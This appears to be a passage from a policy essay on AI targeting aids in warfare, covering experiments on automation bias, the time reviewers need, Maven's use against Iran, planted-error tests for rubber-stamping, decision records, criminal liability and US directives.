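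Lawyers also disagree about when a changed system needs another review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, while Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests a similar test, borrowed from the rules for cyber weapons, under which only significant changes require a new review. Retraining makes it hard to tell which changes are significant, because a model can keep the same purpose but begin to fail on different buildings. A sensible practice would be to repeat the tests after every update and reopen the legal review if the limits notice has changed in a way that could affect an attack.

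States usually keep these reviews secret, so a commander may never see one. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about an aid's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard expected of them. A force can provide this without releasing the whole review by copying the review's conditions into the limits notice and the rules of engagement.

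## Experiments on how people respond to recommendations

A limits notice or a second plan protects civilians only if it changes what the commander does. To find out whether it does, researchers need cases with known answers and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. They can then count four outcomes:

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct use | Over-reliance |
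| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

An approval rate alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. Suppose an aid and a team of analysts each propose the same 100 buildings, 80 military and 20 civilian. Officers approve 70 of the analysts' proposals, including 10 civilian buildings, but only 60 of the aid's. The approval rate is ten points lower for the aid, whichever ten additional buildings the officers reject. If those ten are civilian, the officers would bomb no civilian buildings. If they are military, the officers would bomb as many civilian buildings as before and miss ten more military targets.

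### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. The cadets could tell the two apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, saw advice, and could then change their answer. In a few rounds, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

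The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The 702 had done the same task in an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). That study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. But few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

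| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Adviser described as well tested | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Adviser described as still being tested | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| AI adviser | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Human adviser | 0.061 | 0.111 |

These rates come from the paper's discussion of its results. Its summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures, but it is unclear how often they did so.

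The cadets responded to the description of testing and hardly at all to whether the adviser was an AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not make anyone more accurate in this experiment, because the "well tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The result shows that a line about testing can nearly double how often future officers follow advice, so a force that puts such a line on a screen has to make sure it is true.

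To measure accuracy, the researchers used the trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

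Training may not fully explain the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got only 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy who received a little course credit, while the public answered three years earlier in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove West Point's teaching caused the difference.

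The paper's figures on algorithm aversion are harder to trust. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But "rejected" means that the person did not switch to the correct answer, and the count seems to include people who had already chosen it. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice, and the paper analysed 516, so it seems to have left almost none out. If cadets' first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, as in the practice rounds, most of these "rejections" were cadets keeping a right answer. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

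The design also could not detect errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied these in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with no aid. A targeting aid might fail to mark a clinic, so an experiment that tests only bad recommendations leaves out a serious danger to civilians.

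### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting. They built a detailed replica of an AI targeting aid in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In an earlier description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

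According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI targeting aid, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

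The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of his readers writes in a comment that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. The reader also writes that approval was higher among participants who wanted revenge on the adversary, among men and among people with conservative political views. If so, participants' feelings about the enemy affected decisions that, under the law, should be based on the target and the likely harm.

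The reported outcomes are how often participants approved strikes and how certain they felt, not how often they decided correctly, so the finding cannot show whether personnel judged better or worse with the AI. A participant who refuses a strike because an AI proposed it may have spared a family or let a rocket crew escape. According to the abstract, explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice. But a rise in approval is weak evidence of thought, because three lines of source data could persuade people to approve a bad target as easily as a good one.

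Calling this "aversion" assumes that the aid deserved more trust than it got. An officer who sees a recommendation to bomb an occupied building, without the evidence behind it, has good reason to hesitate, and more reason as the expected harm rises. On this reading, participants were reacting more to the missing evidence than to the machine, which would explain why the gap closed when they saw the sources.

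A comparison between AI and human advisers can also miss automation bias. Suppose personnel approve 80% of an analyst's bad recommendations and 70% of an aid's. They trust the aid less than the analyst, but still far too much. The experiments give good evidence that participants did not prefer advice simply because it came from a machine. Testing whether they relied on the machine too much requires scenarios with right answers.

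The effect of the source data is also less certain than it looks if all the scenarios with that data were in the second experiment, as the reader's comment suggests. The two groups of participants might then have differed in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign people within one experiment to see the sources or not, and would include some sources that should lead them to refuse.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

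In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an Australian experiment in which each decision did have a right answer. They asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a soldier, and could click a mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed this only after "positive identification" of hostile intent, so shooting was correct if the stranger threatened the soldiers with a rifle and wrong if the stranger was holding a camera or phone.

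The researchers added labels like those of object-recognition software to some of the clips, making some labels correct and others incorrect, and left the other clips unlabelled. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. That would be reassuring if their eyes had served them well. In the clips of a stranger leaving a cabin, they often did not. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, the usual kind for such experiments, they imply the following rates:

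| Item the stranger held | Correct decision | Correct in clearer video | Correct in less clear video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 93% | 82% |
| Camera | Do not shoot | 29% | 14% |

So trainees would have shot most of the people carrying a camera. Some of those clips had a correct label, but on average the labels made no detectable difference. The models estimate the effect of labels over all the clips in a series, so they could have missed a benefit limited to the camera clips. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that soldiers can safely ignore an aid when they can see for themselves. Warning people that software may be wrong can lead them to disregard its correct output.

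In the other series, where the stranger held a gun or a phone, trainees were correct about 95% of the time, so labels could do little to improve their accuracy. The estimates are also imprecise. One estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with no effect or a large improvement. With 81 participants, the experiment cannot rule out that labels matter somewhat.

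*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the research, limits the conclusion to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident in what they see. That excludes an officer considering a building flagged as a command post, because any staff would be indoors and out of sight.

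### Status, commands and confidence in the cockpit

Designers of cockpit displays have tested what to show a person who may have to overrule a machine. Much of this work concerns ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses them can make a stall worse.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice forming. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display giving instructions for handling it. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the command display did more harm. The researchers recommend status displays unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly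 reliable.

For the flagged building, "two antennas, one informant, no movement since yesterday" is closer to a status display, while "strike at 22:00" is a command. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to decide what to do about it, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. Similarly, a commander who reads the evidence about a building has to work out how it bears on the legal question. But wrong status information still misled pilots, so leaving out the recommendation doesn't make up for bad evidence.

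McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006) describes a later icing experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence in the current case, updated as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work.

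This is some of the best evidence for showing a score for each case, because experienced pilots made fewer errors in a realistic task. It supports scores that rise and fall with the aid's real accuracy, but gives little support for showing a score of 0.94 that has not been tested. The pilots could also feel within seconds that the aircraft was responding badly, a check that a commander lacks.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third also proposed a route automatically. When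 the computer's route was a poor one, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to sketch their own.

An early proposal can shape how people understand the problem, so the pilots may have judged the weather differently once they had seen a route. The same could happen to a commander who reads "strike now" before looking at who lives next to the target. The experiment varied who proposed a route and when, and its results support letting people think about alternatives before they see the recommendation. They don't show how many options a designer should put on the screen, because the experiment did not compare one computer proposal with four.

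### Explanations, first judgments and evidence alone

Civilian experiments on explanations have given mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did.

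In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues report five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check. On this evidence, a link that opens the drone image at the right spot should help an officer more than a paragraph about how the model weighs antennas.

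A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti reached similar conclusions. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, designs that encourage critical engagement and independent checking reduce automation bias most. Explanations that are too simple or too mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Telling people why an aid fails can also make them trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students pictures of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After seeing an automated aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were. Students who had been given a reason for its mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. A limits notice therefore needs to give an error rate as well as a reason, because a notice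 that says only "often mistakes bus depots for command posts" could reassure an officer about every building that is not a bus depot.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's advice and showing it only when they asked. The 199 online participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. The designs also gave the most help to people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, so a force could not assume that every officer would benefit equally.

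Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, got a less encouraging result with experts. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to find abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so this step made them more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording their findings first did not make the task take longer.

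Talbert's proposal to hide an aid's score until an analyst has recorded a judgment would probably make analysts less likely to defer to a score of 0.94, but more likely to defend a first guess. One remedy would be to require someone who has seen neither answer to review the evidence whenever the analyst and the aid disagree.

An aid can also show evidence and leave out the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), again with choices about food. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices than people without help, but learned nothing about nutrition. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the answer themselves, also made better choices and did learn about nutrition.

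Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, went further and showed people the evidence for and against each possible price band for a house. Participants estimated the band more accurately than when they were given a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right. An equivalent targeting aid would list the signs that a building is a command post beside the signs that it is a family home. This is the most promising of the designs, but judgments about food and house prices are very different from a decision about an air strike, and the participants were members of the public who had time to read the evidence.

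Designers should not expect any of these displays to make a human check reliable by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference overall. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than both. A person adds most when they have information the machine lacks, which in targeting may come from a phone call to a liaison officer or a newer photograph.

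### Evidence for and against rubber-stamping

The military experiments seem to contradict reports from Gaza that officers approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. *Black Box Warfare* itself cites those reports. One of Schneier's readers noticed the discrepancy and wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them.

The reports are also disputed. Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the Israeli military still maintains that trained people make its targeting decisions. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed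 to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". That article appeared in +972 Magazine, which also published the original Lavender investigation, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the investigation.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, quick approvals have a different explanation, but they could still cause harm. An officer ordered to check only that a target is a man may approve it in seconds, whatever he thinks of the software. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior decisions would then be the cause.

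The experiments mostly address a different question from the reports. They test whether people who are free to choose prefer a machine's advice, whereas the reports describe an organisation that, according to its own officers, had already made that choice. An experiment that finds aversion to machine advice therefore doesn't refute the reports of rubber-stamping. A 20-second approval doesn't prove automation bias either, since an officer can process an analyst's list just as quickly.

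Strong evidence shows that experts sometimes follow wrong machine advice even when they are free to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
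|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Judging a flagged building is more like reading a mammogram than identifying an aircraft from a printed guide, because in both the signs are ambiguous and looking harder cannot confirm the answer.

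Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. This is a reason for caution about the West Point result, because one proposed explanation for the cadets' resistance to bad advice is their training in AI.

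Stakes may explain some of the difference between doctors and soldiers, since the Israeli participants became more reluctant as the expected collateral damage rose. But neither a doctor reading a test case nor a participant in a military experiment is putting anyone in danger. In war, an officer may be tired, grieving or afraid for troops under fire, and refusing a strike may feel as dangerous as approving one. The reported link between a desire for revenge and approval suggests that real combat could make officers more willing to approve a strike than they would be in a calm survey.

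The experiments put participants under time pressure, but only briefly. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for an easy visual comparison, and the Australian trainees had about 20 seconds for each clip. Neither group had to read sources, weigh military advantage or answer the next call. People short of time tend to rely on whatever is quickest to use, which may be the picture for a cadet with a guide to wing shapes but is the score for an officer with a long file on a building.

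Repetition could matter even more, but ten aircraft or 12 clips are too few for a habit to form. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A good aid gives its users little practice in catching mistakes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when one image in a hundred did.

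In the West Point experiment the advice was wrong about half the time. Suppose instead that 10 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and that reviewers miss mistakes at the same rate as Wolfe's searchers did. The reviewers would approve three wrong flags along with 990 right ones. If the share of wrong flags then rose to half, perhaps because someone lowered the threshold, reviewers used to approving almost everything might take some time to notice.

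Present evidence does not support the claim that officers naturally defer to AI. The cadets usually kept their own answers, the Israeli personnel preferred human analysts, and the Australian trainees took little notice of labels. But these results do not prove that a human check will work during a campaign, because none of the participants worked through a long queue at the end of a shift with superiors asking for more targets, the conditions in which rubber-stamping has been reported.

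An experiment could get much closer to those conditions without a war. Serving targeting officers could review several hundred realistic files over a few days. Researchers would know the right answer for each file and would include wrong flags at the rate the force expects in the field. They could randomly assign some officers to see only a score, and others to see the sources, the evidence on both sides or a second plan. They could also randomly vary the length of the queue and the pressure from superiors. They would then report how many civilian buildings each group approved and how many military ones it rejected.

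## Time to decide, records and official rules

An aid's display doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. In a 12-hour shift without breaks, a reviewer has six minutes for each recommendation if there are 120, but 20 seconds if there are 2,160.

### Six minutes or 20 seconds

A proper review of the flagged building might take these times, all invented:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the sources, their grades and their dates | 60 seconds |
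| Open the newest image and compare it with an older one | 120 seconds |
| Read the casualty forecast and its conditions | 45 seconds |
| Compare the four options | 45 seconds |
| Record a decision and the reason for it | 60 seconds |
| Total | 5½ minutes |

A reviewer can complete this review in six minutes, but would not get through the sources in 20 seconds. Showing more evidence on the screen would not help, because the reviewer would have to skip most of it in that time.

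At 5½ minutes each, 2,160 reviews take 198 hours, which would require 17 people working a 12-hour shift. A force with one reviewer would have to stop the aid after about 130 recommendations per shift. If the force buys a faster aid and changes nothing else, every review gets shorter, even if no one decided that it should.

An average of six minutes can also be misleading. If ten of the 120 files are difficult and need half an hour each, the other 110 get less than four minutes each. If 60 recommendations arrive in one hour while aircraft are waiting, each gets one minute. A force therefore needs enough reviewers for its busiest hour. It also needs a rule that a recommendation lapses if nobody reviews it in time, since otherwise unreviewed recommendations in a long queue end up being treated as approved targets.

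### Maven's speed and staffing

The best public figures on a real campaign come from two Pentagon officials who spoke at a conference in September 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 342 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). O'Connor gives the same total for the first month, which would be about 430 a day. The other official, James Mazol, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

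Neither official said how many of those users review targets, or how long a review takes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, but he gave no figure.

The pace of the strikes does not prove that reviewers hurried. Eight people splitting the first day's 1,000 or so targets between them could have spent 5½ minutes on each in one 12-hour shift. In the same shift, a team of 167 could have assigned two people to each target for an hour, and 167 is not many for a force with tens of thousands of Maven users. Staff had also prepared some of the targets, including the school in Minab, before the war. But the total of 13,000 leaves out recommendations that reviewers rejected, so they presumably handled more.

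*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. The corps estimated that about 20 people using the system could match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, but it is too little for the review in the table. The corps's goal does not show how American forces staffed the campaign against Iran.

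### The case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious argument when the target is a missile launcher that will fire and drive away within minutes, because a slow decision lets the missile kill people, possibly including civilians in the city where it lands. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, adds that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

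Human Rights Watch argues that a force which chooses an AI-enabled method should not "manufacture the very time pressure" it later uses as an excuse. It wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place, including keeping the speed and scale of any system within what its users can mentally handle.

Much depends on who sets the pace. The enemy sets it when the target is a mobile launcher, while the attacker usually sets it when the target is a building. A surprise attack on hundreds of fixed sites is harder to classify, because the force has a good military reason to hit them all in one night. But the force also chooses the night, so it can review the files in the weeks before and use the last hours to recheck those whose evidence has gone out of date.

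Human Rights Watch's argument also allows much faster work. Suppose that, without an aid, an analyst spends 50 minutes collecting evidence about a building and ten minutes judging it. An aid that collects the evidence in two minutes cuts the total to 12 minutes, so the analyst can handle five buildings an hour instead of one. That gain comes from the software, and the argument gives Human Rights Watch no reason to object to it. If the force then cuts the ten minutes of judgment to 20 seconds, the analyst can handle about 26 buildings an hour, but this further gain comes entirely from giving up the judgment that the law requires.

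There is little evidence that faster targeting protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American military use of AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology arrived. The technology was new, and the rise may have had other causes. Still, those who claim that AI spares civilians need to provide evidence, which they could do by comparing similar strikes with and without it. Feldstein also doubts the military benefit, arguing that leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, yet the war continued.

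The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need time to question it, and their superiors need a way to check whether they do.

### Testing for rubber-stamping

As in the experiments, a high approval rate proves nothing by itself. Reviewers who approve 98 of every 100 recommendations may have made no mistakes if 98 were right, but they must have approved at least 18 wrong ones if only 80 were right.

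Software can also record whether reviewers approve files faster than anyone could read them, never open the sources, or approve weakly supported flags as often as well-supported ones. These patterns can have innocent explanations. For example, an officer might have studied the file the day before or heard an analyst's briefing. And if a force starts requiring officers to open every source, some will open them without reading. These clues are a good reason to test a reviewer, but they do not show that anyone has been rubber-stamping.

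A more direct test is to plant errors in an exercise. Testers mix recommendations they know are wrong with others they know are right, and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers approve. The test needs the right ones because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors. This does not mean that they never miss one, because they may have been lucky. If they miss a share *p* of errors, their chance of catching all 60 is:

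(1 − *p*)^60

If a system's miss rate is 5%, the chance that it misses nothing in 60 test cases is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Testers who see no misses in 60 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 5%, but smaller tests support much weaker conclusions.

| Planted errors | Errors missed | Miss rate in the test | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
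|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 39% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

The top row applies when ten reviewers share 60 planted errors equally, so that each gets six. As a group they may have a miss rate below 5%, but six errors are too few to show that any one reviewer is reliable. The calculation also assumes the errors differ in kind. If all 60 are clinics with rooftop antennas, the result shows only that reviewers can spot such clinics.

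Reviewers who miss only 5% of an aid's errors can still approve many wrong targets. In the invented town, the aid wrongly flags 1,188 civilian buildings, so reviewers who missed 5% would approve about 59 of them.

Exercises probably make reviewers look better than they are. People concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, and an exercise, like an experiment, lacks the fatigue and pressure of a campaign. Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and they tend to make them easy to recognise. They also plant errors more often than errors occur in the field, because matching the real rate would mean preparing far more files. This inflates the results further, since people miss rare errors more often than common ones.

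Airport security services reduce this problem by testing screeners during ordinary work, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Undercover tests can still produce much worse results than managers expect. ABC News reported in 2015 that American testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A military version of this test would be dangerous if a missed error could lead to a real attack. A force could instead give reviewers old files during a normal shift without telling them which are old. The files would have to run on a system that cannot pass an approval to anyone with a weapon. The force would have to do this when the queue was short, so the test would not cover the busiest hours.

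Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them. A record of each decision is one such feature, and a force would have to order it before the software goes into use.

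### Records for later review

For the flagged building, a useful record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| What the record keeps | Entry |
|---|---|
| The screen | Saved copy from 14:02, with a score of 0.94 and a threshold of 0.90 |
| The data | Drone image from 06:10 today; informant's report from three days ago; database as it stood at 13:55 |
| The software | Model version and settings; last update nine days ago |
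| What the reviewer opened | Drone image, for 95 seconds; not the informant's original report |
| What the reviewer changed or rejected | Replaced the bomb with a smaller one; rejected the immediate strike |
| Decision and reason | Wait until 18:00 for a second report, because the artillery fire is light |

The record has to include a copy of the screen because the data and the model both change. If investigators ran the case again a year later, the aid might give the building a different score, such as 0.70, and they would not know what the reviewer had seen.

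Such a record helps investigators find where a mistake began. If a building that was struck turns out to have been a school, there are three main possibilities. The force's data may not have shown that it was a school, which points to a failure in gathering intelligence. The data may have shown it but the screen did not, which points to those who designed or configured the aid. Or the screen may have shown it, in which case the reviewer has to explain why they went ahead. States can hardly fulfil their duty to investigate war crimes if they cannot tell these three cases apart.

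The Dutch state lost the Chora case in part because it could not produce the newer intelligence that it thought must have existed. The court ruled 15 years after the bombing, so records deleted after two or three years may be gone when a court asks for them. A force should also start keeping the record before the attack, since it cannot know in advance which attacks someone will later question.

Zwanenburg objects that keeping records in combat is a burden. This is a fair objection when soldiers would have to write notes under fire, but a weaker one when software saves its own screens. At two megabytes each, even 2,160 saved screens a day would fill only about four gigabytes. The reviewer's only extra task is to give a reason, which takes a minute in the invented review.

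Storing more data will not fix some weaknesses in the record. It can show that a file was open for 95 seconds, but not that anyone understood it. Tired reviewers may paste the same reason into every file. A unit under investigation might also alter its own log, so another part of the force should hold a copy. Since the log would contain secret sources and reveal how the force chooses targets, only investigators with security clearance could see all of it, but they could still publish findings about what the screen had shown.

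### Criminal liability

A record also matters for deciding whether anyone committed a crime. Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts treat a targeting aid as a "digital subordinate", so that commanders answer for it too. They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders for this purpose.

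Scharf and Bazzy would also adapt accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit a crime. They would treat the aid as a "digital co-perpetrator", and people who knowingly relied on it in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely could be guilty. Scharf and Bazzy prefer these approaches to strict liability, which other lawyers have suggested and which would not require proof of fault. They think judges could adapt the existing doctrines without new treaty rules.

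The proposal about knowing reliance is the more promising of the two because it depends on what a person knew, which a good record can help to prove. If an officer had seen a notice that only 14% of the aid's flags are right and kept approving them in 20 seconds each, the notice and the times would be strong evidence of recklessness. An officer whose screen wrongly showed 94% would have a much better defence, and investigators would look instead at whoever put that figure there.

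The comparison with a subordinate works less well. Command responsibility requires that someone committed a crime the commander should have prevented or punished, and software cannot be guilty of a crime because it has no intentions. The doctrine also requires effective control over the people responsible, which a programmer at a private company does not have over an army's officers. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The article does not expressly cover forms of participation such as command responsibility, but defence lawyers would probably argue that the same caution should apply.

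Any rule that depends on what officers knew could also discourage testing. A force that measures its aid's error rate creates evidence against officers who ignore that rate, so it might prefer not to measure it. To remove that incentive, states would have to treat the failure to test as a fault in itself. The tribunal in the Hostages case took a similar approach when it refused to accept generals' failure to read reports as an excuse.

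### What official texts require

The US Department of Defense has a binding, department-wide policy on autonomy in weapons, but it hardly applies to targeting aids. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not considered weapon systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

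The directive counts pointing out possible targets to an operator as one of the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It requires the operator's display to be readily understandable and to give feedback on the system's status. Oddly, this requirement does not clearly apply if planning software points out the same target on a screen at headquarters. Even for weapons, the directive does not require the display to show how old the evidence about a building is.

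On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and called for tighter definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a simple way to bring targeting aids under the directive. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the provisions described here are those of 2023.

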